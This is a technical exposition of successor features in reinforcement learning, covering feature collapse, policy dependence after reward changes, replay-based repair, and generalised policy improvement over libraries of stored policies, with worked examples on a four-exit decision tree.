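Other methods learn features before the agent has seen any reward. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, trained a network to find aspects of a scene that can change independently, such as an object's position and its colour. They divided the range of each aspect into intervals and gave each interval a feature that is 1 when the aspect's value falls inside it. During a long period of free play, the agent learned to control and predict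 these features. For a new task, it only had to fit $w$ by regression. The approach can handle tasks such as sorting objects by colour, but not tasks in which the order of the steps matters, such as cooking a meal.

How well successor features transfer depends heavily on the choice of reward-free features. Features that describe the agent's observations in detail can still be a poor basis for representing the rewards it will meet. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* compared several kinds of features on the same stored datasets. Successor features did well with Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are functions that change gradually between states close together in time. Their performance was inconsistent when the features came from autoencoders (networks that compress an observation and then reconstruct it), models of the next state, or several other methods.

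### When the features collapse

Training $\phi$ and $\psi$ together by reducing the error in the Bellman equation for $\psi$ avoids a separate phase, but it can collapse the features to a constant. The error is zero if every state has the same features $c$ and every prediction is $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a network can satisfy the equation in any environment by outputting 0.1 for every feature and 1 for every prediction. All actions then have the same value under every reward. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* proves that this constant solution has zero error and also shows the collapse in practice. In a two-room maze, the predictions for different states came to point in almost the same direction during training.

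Fixed features, including random ones, cannot collapse, but learned features need something to keep them distinct. Some methods require the network to reconstruct its input from $\phi$, which preserves information but may also preserve a lot of irrelevant detail. Others push the features to be orthogonal, which adds substantial computation, or train them in advance.

*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* drops the Bellman error for $\psi$ and uses two ordinary losses instead:

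$$L_w = \tfrac12\big(r - \bar\phi(s')^\top w\big)^2, \qquad L_\psi = \tfrac12\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \psi(s',a',w)^\top w - \psi(s,a,w)^\top w\big)^2$$

Here the agent receives the reward when it moves into $s'$. The reward loss adjusts only $w$, because the stop-gradient, marked by the bar over $\phi$, prevents this loss from changing the features. Without it, if most rewards are zero, the network could reduce its error by shrinking all the features towards zero. The value loss trains $\psi$ and the part of the network that produces $\phi$. Constant features no longer give zero error, because rewards differ between states.

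The paper includes a proof that minimising these losses also minimises the usual error for $\psi$. But for any given $w$, the value loss depends on $\psi$ only through the product $\psi^\top w$, so very different predictions can fit equally well. In the tree, with one feature per exit and the old rewards, the correct prediction for going left is 0.81 visits to A. A false prediction of 0.54 visits to C gives the same value, because 0.54 × 6 is also 3.24. When A's reward rises to 8, the correct prediction gives 6.48 and the false one still gives 3.24. Training on varied rewards would help distinguish the two. This ambiguity may be one reason the method lost most of its return each time the goal changed in the maze of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues.

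Its own tests were more encouraging. Agents learned from images in two-dimensional and three-dimensional mazes, alternating twice between two tasks, with the replay memory emptied at each switch. In one three-dimensional maze, a green box gave a reward of +1 and a yellow box gave −1, and the second task swapped them. The simple method learned at least as well as a DQN variant and the other successor-feature agents, and generally adapted better to the later tasks. Constraints such as reconstruction and orthogonality often slowed learning. When the floor in some rooms was made slippery enough to replace at least 30% of the chosen actions with random ones, the other successor-feature agents failed to learn the second task. A small network could also recover the true successor representation from the learned $\psi$ with low error, so the predictions did contain information about the maze. But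 the agents had between one and five million steps of practice on each maze task, so these results are mostly evidence of fast relearning, not of good performance before any practice.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Suppose an agent collects boxes and triangles, each either orange or blue. Orange boxes and blue triangles give a reward of 1, and the other two combinations give -1. If the features record colour and shape separately, the best weighted sum predicts a reward of zero for every object. Better estimates of $w$ or $\psi$ would not help, because the average numbers of orange objects and of boxes do not determine how many orange boxes the agent will collect.

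Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, keep the whole distribution of future features instead of their sum. If the features are discrete, their function $\xi$ gives the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to meet each possible feature vector $f$:

$$\xi^\pi(s,a,f) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\big(\phi(s_t) = f\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\Big]$$

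An action's value is then $Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_f R(f)\,\xi^\pi(s,a,f)$ for any reward function $R$ of the features. $\xi^\pi$ is the successor representation with feature vectors in place of states, and the agent can learn it with the same kind of update. After each step, the agent moves the entry for every $f$ towards $\gamma$ times the corresponding entry at the next state, plus 1 if $f$ is the feature vector it just observed.

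Reinke and Alameda-Pineda compared the method with successor features and Q-learning on 300 tasks with coloured boxes and triangles. Both predictive agents could reuse policies from earlier tasks. When the features were supplied, the new method earned the most, whether or not the rewards were weighted sums of them. It performed about as well as successor features when the best weighted sum fitted the rewards with an average error of 0.125, but successor features earned less than half as much as the new method when that error was 1.625. The advantage on weighted-sum rewards is harder to explain, since both methods can evaluate those correctly. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda suspect that $\xi$ is easier for a function approximator to learn.

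A second test used a car-like agent whose features were its distances from three markers. Each task rewarded one or two preferred distances from each marker. A weighted sum of the features cannot express such a reward because it can only favour being nearer to a marker or farther from it. The new method did best when it had the true features and reward functions, and successor features did worse than plain Q-learning. But every version of either method that had to learn its features or rewards did worse than Q-learning, because the learning procedure assumed that rewards were weighted sums. The more general representation helps only if the agent can get an accurate description of the new reward.

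Continuous features also make $\xi$ require many predictions. The agent in the driving task divided each distance into intervals and learned a separate distribution for each marker, which works if the total reward is a sum of one term per marker. With 11 intervals per feature, three features require 33 predictions for each action in a state. A reward that depends on combinations of distances would require 1,331, and each further feature would multiply that number by 11.

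## Why a prediction made under one policy misleads after the reward changes

Under a new reward, a stored successor representation gives the value of following the old policy. To choose well, the agent needs the value of the best policy for the new reward, which can be much higher. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that successor features do not directly provide that policy.

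### A wrong turn in the four-exit tree

Suppose the designer tells the agent that the reward at exit B is now 9. The old policy takes A at L, so the stored row for going left contains no visits to B. The agent therefore still values going left at 3.24, compared with 4.86 for going right, and it goes right. Going left and taking B would have given it 7.29, which is 2.43 more on every trip.

The agent's predictions correctly describe where the old policy leads, and its reward function is up to date, so more practice on the usual route would change nothing. Its mistake is to treat the value of going left and then taking A as the value of going left in general.

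If the agent started at L, it would choose correctly. It would compare the two exits, each one step away, find values of 3.6 for A and 8.1 for B, and leave by B. The agent can choose its next action, but its stored predictions assume that it follows the old policy after that. One step of improvement therefore corrects the decision at L, but the agent still evaluates the decision at S as if it would later take A. As a result, it goes right at S and never reaches L, where it would choose B.

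### Recomputing the predictions

An agent that knows the dynamics can correct the mistake by updating its policy and computing $M$ again. The greedy choices from the first calculation form a new policy, which goes right at S, takes B at L and takes C at R. Under this policy, the row for going left contains 0.81 visits to B, so going left is worth 7.29 and the agent switches. In general, round $k$ consists of three steps:

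$$M^{\pi_k} = (I-\gamma P^{\pi_k})^{-1}, \qquad V^{\pi_k} = M^{\pi_k} r, \qquad \pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^{\pi_k}(s')$$

Repeating these steps is called policy iteration, a standard way of planning with a known model. No round makes the policy worse, and there are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, so the process ends with an optimal policy.

In a tree, each round settles the decisions one level further back from the exits. The first round corrected the choice at L, and the second corrected the choice at S. A tree ten choices deep could need ten rounds. The stored table provides only the first evaluation, so the agent has to compute a new one for every later round. Inverting the matrix for 10,000 states takes on the order of a trillion operations. An agent with only one reward function can also solve for $V^\pi$ directly, without computing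 $M$. Storing $M$ therefore saves computation when the agent evaluates one policy under many rewards, but it saves little when each reward requires several rounds of planning.

### Predictions made under random behaviour

The stored predictions leave out B because the old policy never takes it. Under a policy that picks every action with equal probability, they would include all four exits. The row for going left would contain 0.405 visits each to A and B, and the row for going right would contain the same for C and D. With B's reward at 9, the value of going left is then 0.405 × (4 + 9) = 5.265, and the value of going right is 0.405 × 6 = 2.43. The agent goes left, compares the two exits at L directly and takes B, earning the full 7.29 without recomputing its predictions.

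Now suppose A's reward falls to −20 while B's stays at 9. The best plan is still to go left and take B. But the predicted value of going left is now 0.405 × (−20 + 9) = −4.455, against 2.43 for going right, so the agent goes right, takes C and again earns 4.86 instead of 7.29. The prediction for going left is too low because it assumes a random policy, which would take A half the time, while the agent would avoid A.

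In this tree, the random policy's predictions lead to the right choice only if A's reward is above −3. The method can also fail without penalties. If A's reward were still 4 but L had three more exits with zero reward, the predicted value of going left would be 0.81 × 13/5 = 2.106, and the agent would go right. The default representation also uses a single fixed policy, but it gives better outcomes more weight instead of taking a plain average.

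### Moving the goal around a grid

*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) tests what happens when the goal moves but the dynamics stay the same. It compares two agents on a 10 × 10 grid, where each step carries a 5% chance of slipping sideways. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. One agent learns successor features, and the other uses fitted Q-iteration, which learns action values from batches of transitions. Both have a separate feature for every combination of state and action, so they can represent any reward function and any value function exactly.

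With a single fixed goal, the successor-feature agent learned more slowly. Lehnert and colleagues suggest this is because it had to learn a full reward model before it could estimate values well.

In the first transfer test, the start and the goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, cycling through three positions. After each move, the successor-feature agent reset its reward weights to zero but kept its predictions. Its performance fell much less than the Q-iteration agent's. A version that also reset its predictions did much worse, so the stored predictions were useful.

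The second test moved the goal to a different corner every 100 episodes, with the start always in the opposite corner, so the best action changed across most of the grid. The successor-feature agent still did better, averaging 34.50 steps per episode against 99.46 for fitted Q-iteration, where the shortest route takes 18. But the training error for its successor features repeatedly swung between very low and high values, which Lehnert and colleagues attribute partly to the agent relearning its predictions for each corner. This is good evidence that old predictions are a useful starting point for learning, but the agent could not use them unchanged for a new corner.

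In a third run, the agent again had to reach different corners but took a random action on 30% of its steps throughout. It learned the first task over 400 episodes, then hit the limit of 200 steps per episode when the goal moved. When a goal like the first one returned, the agent reached it easily. It had kept its first solution and learned nothing that worked for the other corners.

Lehnert and colleagues explain the problem with a small example with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads from state 1 to state 2. From state 2, $a$ leads to state 3 and $b$ leads to state 4. In one task, taking $a$ in state 2 earns a reward of 1 and taking $b$ earns nothing, and the other task swaps these rewards. The best policy starts with $a$ in both tasks, but the successor features for that first action differ:

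$$\psi^{aa}(1,a) = \phi(1,a) + \gamma\,\phi(2,a) + \gamma^2\psi^{aa}(3,a)$$

$$\psi^{ab}(1,a) = \phi(1,a) + \gamma\,\phi(2,b) + \gamma^2\psi^{ab}(4,a)$$

The superscripts give the actions that each policy takes in states 1 and 2. Changing the action in state 2 changes the correct prediction in state 1, even though the action there is still $a$. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features do not transfer between optimal policies and can only give the agent a starting point in searching for a new one. The outdated prediction does no harm in this example because no other first action is better. The four-exit tree adds an alternative first action, so the same kind of error makes the agent choose the wrong one.

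### Exploration or policy dependence?

Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failed run to policy dependence: the best policy changed so much that the agent could not adjust its old predictions to the new task. But the run also gave the agent much less chance of finding the new goal. In the successful corner test, the agent acted entirely at random in the first episode after each change. It then reduced its random actions gradually towards 10%, following the rule

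$$\varepsilon_t = 0.9 \times 0.95^t + 0.1$$

where $t$ counts episodes since the change. An episode could last 4,000 steps. In the failed run, the agent never had a fully random phase and each episode stopped after 200 steps. The goal also moved every 400 episodes instead of every 100, although this gave the agent more time to adapt.

These differences could account for the whole failure. An agent moving at random needs about 600 steps on average to get from one corner of this grid to the opposite one. It would almost always find the goal within 4,000 steps, but usually not within 200. If the agent acts randomly on only 30% of steps and its other actions keep pushing it towards the old corner, it will reach a goal nine cells in the other direction in fewer than one episode in a million, and it can't learn the new reward weights without reaching the goal.

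Policy dependence could have made the search harder by steering the agent towards the old goal, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed. The researchers could have measured this by giving the agent the correct reward weights each time the goal moved and testing it before any relearning. In the tree example, the agent knows every reward and still turns the wrong way, so policy dependence can cause a failure by itself, even if poor exploration caused most of the failure in the experiment.

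### Three tests with the new information supplied

Russek and colleagues also removed the need to explore. In 10 × 10 mazes, they placed simulated agents at or next to whatever had changed, let them learn about it there, and then checked whether the agents' values at the starting position implied the right route. The agents did not practice the full route after the change. The researchers ran each test 500 times with each algorithm.

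The first test, latent learning, was the maze task described earlier. In the second, a detour task, the agent learned a route to a reward, and the researchers then blocked the route with a wall that the agent could discover only from the neighbouring cell. This changes the dynamics rather than the reward, but it tests whether an agent can revise distant predictions after learning about a change in one place.

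The third test was policy revaluation, in which a new reward changes the best choice at a later state and therefore at an earlier one. The agent first learned to reach a reward of 10 from two starting points. A reward of 20 then appeared elsewhere in the maze, and the researchers placed the agent there 20 times so that it learned the amount. From one of the old starting points, the agent then had to choose the larger reward over the familiar one.

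| Agent | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State values with one step of look-ahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR-TD (learns $M$ from its own moves) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| SR-MB (recomputes $M$ before each choice) | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, 10 replayed moves | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, 10,000 replayed moves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
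| Dyna-Q, 10 replayed moves | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna-Q, 10,000 replayed moves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Russek and colleagues varied the learning rates and the amount of random action, but none of the settings they tried let a failing algorithm pass.

SR-TD fails the detour task because when the agent runs into the wall, it updates only the successor-matrix row for the cell beside it. The rows for cells further back still predict visits to the far side of the wall, and they change only when the agent walks through those cells again.

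SR-MB adapts to the wall because it stores a one-step model. It also records how often it has chosen each action in each state. Before every decision, it combines the two into $P^\pi$ and recomputes $M^\pi$, which updates every row at once to reflect the wall. In policy revaluation, though, the recorded choices lead away from the larger reward. SR-MB's one-step model is correct and it uses the new reward, but the recomputed $M^\pi$ still predicts where the old choices would lead, so it can mislead as badly as an old stored one.

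Russek and colleagues restricted SR-MB in this way because they were modelling a brain in which one stage predicts future states and a later stage evaluates them. The first stage therefore could not use rewards to choose a new policy. Without that restriction, the agent could replace its recorded choices with greedy ones and repeat the calculation, which is policy iteration.

### Repair by replay

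SR-Dyna repairs the predictions gradually from stored transitions. It keeps a row for every state-action pair, counting future visits to all such pairs. When it replays a move from $s$ to $s'$, it asks which action would be best in $s'$ under the current reward weights and updates the row as if it had taken that action:

$$M(s,a,:) \leftarrow M(s,a,:) + \eta\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma M(s',a^*,:) - M(s,a,:)\,\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} M(s',a',:)\,w$$

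Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ marks the current state and action. Using $a^*$ in the update lets the agent move away from its old policy. An update that used the action the agent actually took next would only teach it more about its past behaviour.

In the four-exit tree, suppose the agent has already learned that leaving by B leads to B. It then replays the move from S to L with the reward at B set to 9. B is now the best action at L, so the update shifts some of the predicted visits from A to B. With $\eta = 0.3$, the rate that Russek and colleagues used, the value of going left rises from 3.24 to 4.455 after one replay and to about 5.31 after two. The second value exceeds the 4.86 for going right, so two replays of this move are enough to correct the choice.

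SR-Dyna needs many more replays in a maze because corrections must travel back through a long series of states, and it picks the moves to replay at random. The maze has at most 400 state-action pairs, so 10,000 replays cover each pair at least 25 times on average. That is a lot of computation for one new reward, although the agent can do it while resting rather than when it has to act. Russek and colleagues expect that choosing the moves more carefully would reduce the number of replays needed.

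Dyna-Q replays transitions in the same way but updates ordinary action values. With 10,000 replays it also passed all three tests, so a successor representation is not essential for this kind of repair. The representation helps when there is time for only a few replays. With 10 replays, SR-Dyna could still pass the latent-learning test, while Dyna-Q passed none.

### Separate maps and broader policies

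Replay adapts the agent's predictions to the new reward by overwriting the old predictions, so the agent has to relearn them if the old reward returns. Madarasz (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, proposed keeping several successor representations, or maps, each for a cluster of similar reward functions. A map contains no rewards, but the agent learned it while pursuing particular ones, so it poorly describes places that weren't on the way to those goals. Madarasz's method tries to use the map's dependence on past rewards by matching each new task to a map that the agent learned for similar rewards.

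To judge similarity, the agent averages the rewards it received up to three steps before and after each visited state, giving more weight to those closer in time. Each cluster has its own estimate of these averages across the maze. The agent starts out favouring clusters that have fitted often in the past, but leaves some probability for a new one. It then compares its recent averages with each cluster's estimates and updates the probability that the cluster fits the current task, so it doesn't need a signal when the task changes. On every step, it draws a cluster according to these probabilities and uses that cluster's map and the current reward weights to choose an action.

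Suppose an agent in the four-exit tree has one map from tasks that favoured C and another from tasks that favoured B. When the reward at B is 9 again, the second map gives the correct value of 7.29 for going left. But the first time the reward at B is 9, the agent has no such map and has to learn it.

Madarasz first tested the method in an 8 × 8 maze where the start and goal changed every 20 episodes and the agents knew each new goal. Because the maze had internal walls, an agent using predictions made under a random policy could not always choose the best action. Over 4,500 episodes, an agent with four clustered maps took about 34,100 steps, 14% fewer than the 39,800 taken by an agent with a single map. An agent with a fixed assignment of maps to the four quarters of the maze took 38,500. An agent using generalised policy improvement (GPI), which takes the action with the highest value under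 any stored policy, took 40,000.

The second experiment hid the goal and added puddles. The agent lost 1 point each time it entered one. Madarasz also tried two exploration bonuses. One temporarily raised the agent's reward estimates everywhere by the same amount. The other raised them most in places where the current cluster usually had rewards. The table shows total reward in thousands.

| Agent | No bonus | Constant bonus | Both bonuses |
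|---|---|---|---|
| Four clustered maps | 13.3 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| One map | 12.0 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Four maps, chosen at random | 11.9 | 20.2 | 21.6 |

Adding the constant bonus to the single-map agent raised the total by 8,100, while replacing the single map with clustered maps, without a bonus, raised it by only 1,300. Exploration therefore mattered more than storing separate predictions once the agents had to find the goal themselves, although the clustered agent also made the best use of the bonuses. GPI earned 20,100 without a bonus, but it isn't directly comparable with the other agents because it received a signal whenever the reward changed.

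In a continuous version of the maze, Madarasz replaced the tables with neural networks. The clustered agent with both bonuses earned 32,400, compared with 31,000 for a single network with the constant bonus and 24,100 for a single network with none. The difference between the two agents with bonuses was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first experiment is better evidence for separate maps, because the agents in it were given the goal and the differences between them did not depend on which one found it first.

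Mehralian (2020), in *Robust Policy Gradient with Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make a single policy less specialised. The agent trains for the worst reward weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original weights $w_0$. With successor features, that worst case has a simple form:

$$\min_{\|w-w_0\|\le\varepsilon} \psi^\pi(s)^\top w = \psi^\pi(s)^\top w_0 - \varepsilon\,\|\psi^\pi(s)\|$$

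The penalty is smaller when the policy spreads its visits over several features. In the four-exit tree with its old rewards and one feature per exit, the agent would start taking A on some trips once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 2, but B only once $\varepsilon$ exceeded about 7.2, because B originally gave no reward. The agent therefore has to give up a lot of reward on its first task to prepare for very different future rewards.

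Mehralian found the same trade-off in a simulated control task. The agent moved a point around a square and was penalized for effort and for the point's squared distance from a goal. After the goal moved, agents with an intermediate $\varepsilon$ adapted faster than agents without this training. A large $\varepsilon$ made the policy too cautious and prevented efficient transfer.

### How close the old policy has to be

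A small change in reward limits how much an agent can lose by keeping its old policy. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the value of any policy changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The old policy can lose that much while another policy gains as much, so an agent that keeps a policy that was optimal under the old reward loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the new optimum. Mehralian gives a similar bound based on the distance between reward weights, but omits the necessary factor of 2.

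The bound is very loose. In the tree, B's reward rises by 9, so the bound is 180 at $\gamma = 0.9$, while the actual loss is 2.43. A large change in reward can also be harmless. For example, adding 100 to the reward at every exit would not change any decision.

Mehralian also found that the direction of a change can matter, not just its size. In one test, the goal moved from near a corner of the square to the centre, and in another it moved the opposite way. The reward weights changed by the same amount in both, but the agents adapted much more slowly when the goal moved away from the centre. Mehralian attributes this to exploration. The agents started each episode at a random point, but the policy for the central goal kept them near the centre, so they rarely visited the corner.

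A more exact measure compares the policies themselves. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the best policy for the new reward, and calculate both values with the new reward. Both satisfy $V = r + \gamma P V$ with their own transition matrix. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} = M^{\pi'}\,\gamma\,(P^{\pi'} - P^{\pi})\,V^{\pi}$$

The part after $M^{\pi'}$ gives, for each state, the gain from following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. This gain is zero wherever the two policies choose the same action. Multiplying by $M^{\pi'}$ weights each state's gain by how often the new policy visits that state.

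With B at 9, the new policy differs from the old one at S and L. Going left at S and then following the old policy loses 1.62. Taking B instead of A at L gains 4.5, and the new policy visits L 0.9 times after discounting, which contributes 4.05. The net gain is 2.43, which equals the agent's loss. The agent could not lose more than this, because acting greedily on the re-evaluated predictions is never worse than following the old policy. When A's reward rose to 8 instead, the policies differed only at S, so the greedy choice there removed the whole loss.

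In the grid used by Lehnert and colleagues, moving the goal by one cell leaves the best action unchanged in most places, since a step towards the old goal is usually also a step towards the new one. Moving the goal to another corner changes the best action along most of the route. Reusing the old policy's predictions therefore works as long as the new best policy stays close to the old one in states that the new policy visits often and where a different action would greatly change the return.

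## Reusing a library of past policies

An agent that has stored the successor features of several past policies can evaluate all of them under a new reward and, for each action, use the highest predicted value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement (GPI). In the four-exit tree, GPI corrects the wrong turn at S as long as one of the stored policies takes exit B at L. The method therefore depends heavily on which policies the agent keeps.

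### Taking the highest prediction for each action

After learning a task, the agent saves the successor features $\psi^{\pi_i}$ of the policy it learned. When a new task arrives, it gets the reward weights $w$, either from a designer or by fitting them to reward samples. It then multiplies every stored prediction by $w$ and takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

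Suppose the agent in the tree has two policies. The old one goes right at S, takes A at L and takes C at R. The agent learned the other when B had a reward of 5 and the other exits had a reward of 0, so it goes left at S and takes B at L. C and D had the same reward in that task, so assume this policy takes D at R. The table shows the values of both policies when the rewards are 4 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C.

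| Choice | Old policy | Policy for B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At S, go left | 3.24 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| At S, go right | 4.86 | 0 | 4.86 |
| At L, leave by A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| At L, leave by B | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| At R, leave by C | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| At R, leave by D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPI goes left at S and takes B at L, which earns the full 7.29 without any practice on the new task.

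Following the policy for B would have earned as much as GPI from S, but GPI can do better than every policy it draws on. Suppose half of the episodes start at S and half at R. The old policy then earns 5.13 on average and the policy for B earns 3.645. GPI goes left from S and takes C from R, and earns 6.345 on average.

Without successor features, the agent would have to work out the value of each old policy under the new reward from scratch. Barreto and colleagues point out that it could use the same amount of computation for several rounds of ordinary policy improvement, which might well give a better policy. With successor features, evaluating 250 policies with four actions and four features takes only 4,000 multiplications per decision, not counting the work of looking up or computing the predictions.

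### Never worse than the best stored policy

Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state and action. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value of an action under any stored policy. Suppose the agent takes $a$ in $s$, lets GPI choose the next action, and is then credited with $Q_{\max}$ for that choice. GPI picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, so this is worth at least as much as following any stored policy $\pi_i$:

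$$r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b) \;\ge\; r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s')) = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The inequality holds for every $i$, so the left side is at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. Using GPI to choose two actions before the credit, then three, and so on never lowers the total. In the limit, GPI chooses every action, and the total becomes the GPI policy's true value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

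Real agents have only estimates of these values. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the full theorem (their Theorem 1) gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, errors of 0.1 could therefore reduce the return by up to 2. Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. In the tree, if one policy's predicted visits to C after going right were too high by more than half, going right would appear to be worth more than 7.29, and the agent would wrongly choose it. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the agent kept training whichever stored predictions had produced the highest value. It could do this because it had saved the reward weights for which it learned each policy.

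### How far from the best possible policy

Theorem 1 compares GPI with the library, which may contain nothing useful. Theorem 2 compares it with the best policy for the new task. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, then

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The proof uses the earlier bound for keeping an old policy, which loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ when no reward changes by more than $\delta$. Between tasks $w$ and $w_j$, no reward differs by more than $\phi_{\max}\|w - w_j\|$. GPI does at least as well as the policy for the nearest stored task, apart from the effect of estimation errors, so it inherits that policy's bound.

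With one feature per exit, the new task in the tree has weights (4, 9, 6, 0). Its distance from the old task, (4, 0, 6, 0), is 9, and its distance from the task that rewarded only B, (0, 5, 0, 0), is $\sqrt{68}$, or about 8.25. The theorem's bound on the loss is therefore about 165. The actual loss is zero, and no policy starting from S could lose more than 7.29.

Part of the gap comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which allows for rewards that differ between the tasks on every step forever, whereas the agent collects only one reward per episode. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect the best policy. The policy for B would be just as good for a task in which exit B gave a reward of 9 and the other exits gave 0. Using that task reduces the distance to $\sqrt{52}$ and the bound to 144, which is still too loose to be a useful estimate.

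The theorem is more useful as a proof that a finite library can be enough. Its bound shrinks to zero as the nearest stored task gets closer and the predictions become exact, so a dense enough library guarantees any chosen accuracy over a bounded range of tasks. But the required density is impractical. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, every task must lie within 0.05 of a stored one. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, a regular grid of stored tasks needs 841 policies for two features and 2.56 million for four. In the tree, however, a library of four policies, one for each exit, contains an optimal policy for every set of exit rewards.

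### A library that never takes B

If A gave more reward than B in every past task, every stored policy takes A at L. GPI then makes the same mistake as an agent with only the old policy and loses 2.43. Storing more policies of this kind would not help. Theorem 1 still holds, because 4.86 is the highest return from S of any policy in the library.

To fix this, the library needs one policy that would take B from L, even if that policy normally goes right at S and never reaches L. For example, the best policy for a task in which the reward is 1 at B and 6 at C goes right at S. But its prediction for going left includes 0.81 visits to B, which is enough for GPI to value the move at 7.29. The agent must learn that prediction accurately, which requires some experience at L.

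### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI in the four-room experiment described earlier. For each of the 250 tasks, they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class of object, while reaching the goal always earned a reward of 1. Each time the rewards changed, the agent saved its current successor features and started a new set as a copy of them. It chose actions by GPI over all the policies it had stored so far.

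The researchers compared this agent with ordinary Q-learning and with probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that also keeps every past policy. At the start of each episode, the reuse method picks a past policy at random, favouring those that have scored well on the current task, and mixes its actions with those of the policy being learned. The reuse method has to try an old policy to find out how good it is, whereas GPI can calculate this from the reward weights.

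The GPI agent's average return was more than twice that of policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The advantage first appeared in the second task and was clear from the third, as expected if it came from past policies. The Q-learning agent started each task with fresh values because it did significantly worse when it kept the old ones, which is direct evidence of negative transfer when only the reward changes.

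By the end, the GPI agent held 250 policies with 1,808 learned weights each, or about 450,000 weights in total, compared with 452 for Q-learning. More policies don't always help. In Madarasz's maze with known goals, GPI did no better than a single successor map.

The second experiment used a simulated two-jointed robot arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The closer the arm's tip was to the target, the higher the reward. The agent trained on four of the targets in turn, with 200,000 transitions for each, and the researchers tested it on all 12. Its successor features came from four neural networks, one for each training target. A DQN agent received the coordinates of the current target as an extra input.

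The GPI agent soon came close to optimal performance on each target it practised, and its performance on the other targets improved at the same time, including the eight it never trained on. This is good evidence that a small library can serve new tasks. However, the agent's features measured closeness to all 12 targets, so the designers had to know where the test targets were, and during training the agent was already learning to predict how near each policy would bring the arm to them. The weight vectors for any two targets were also the same distance apart, $\sqrt{2}$, whether the targets were neighbours or on opposite sides, so Theorem 2 could not explain which test targets would be easy.

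### Storing policies by distance

Barreto and colleagues suggest using the distance between reward weights to limit the size of the library. The agent could store a new policy only if its task is farther than some threshold from every stored task. When memory is full, it could replace the policy for the nearest task.

This rule takes little computation, but it can keep the wrong policies. Suppose the library contains the old policy and has room for one more before B's reward rises to 9. A task with weights (9.1, 9, 6, 0) is only 5.1 away from the coming task, but its best policy takes A at L, so GPI would still send the agent right. The task that rewarded only B is 8.25 away, and adding its policy would remove the whole loss. Using distance can also make the agent store duplicates. Multiplying every reward in the old task by ten moves its weights by about 65 without changing the best policy.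 Rescaling all weight vectors to the same length would avoid these duplicates, but the agent still couldn't tell from the distances which policies take B.

### Preparing for the worst reward

An agent that can choose its own practice tasks can look for gaps in its library. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, start with one policy and repeatedly find the weights for which the current library does worst:

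$$\bar w = \arg\min_{\|w\|\le 1}\; \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i\top} w$$

Here $\psi^{\pi_i}$ is the average prediction from the starting states. Finding $\bar w$ is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve quickly. The agent then trains a policy for $\bar w$, adds it to the library and repeats the search. It stops when the new policy does no better on $\bar w$ than the library already did.

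In the tree, if the first policy takes exit C, the worst reward of length 1 is a penalty of 1 at C, which gives a value of −0.81. The agent then learns a second policy that takes another exit, say A. The worst reward now penalises A and C equally, and the value rises to −0.57. With three exits covered, the value is −0.47. With all four covered, it is −0.405, and the worst reward penalises every exit equally, so no policy can avoid the penalty.

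Zahavy and colleagues prove that each addition strictly improves the worst case and that, when the method stops, no single additional policy could improve it. To make the analysis manageable, they assume the agent picks one stored policy for the whole task. GPI does at least as well with the same library, so the guarantee carries over. To save memory, the agent can also discard every policy that isn't among the best for $\bar w$ without weakening the current worst-case guarantee, although it may do worse on other rewards.

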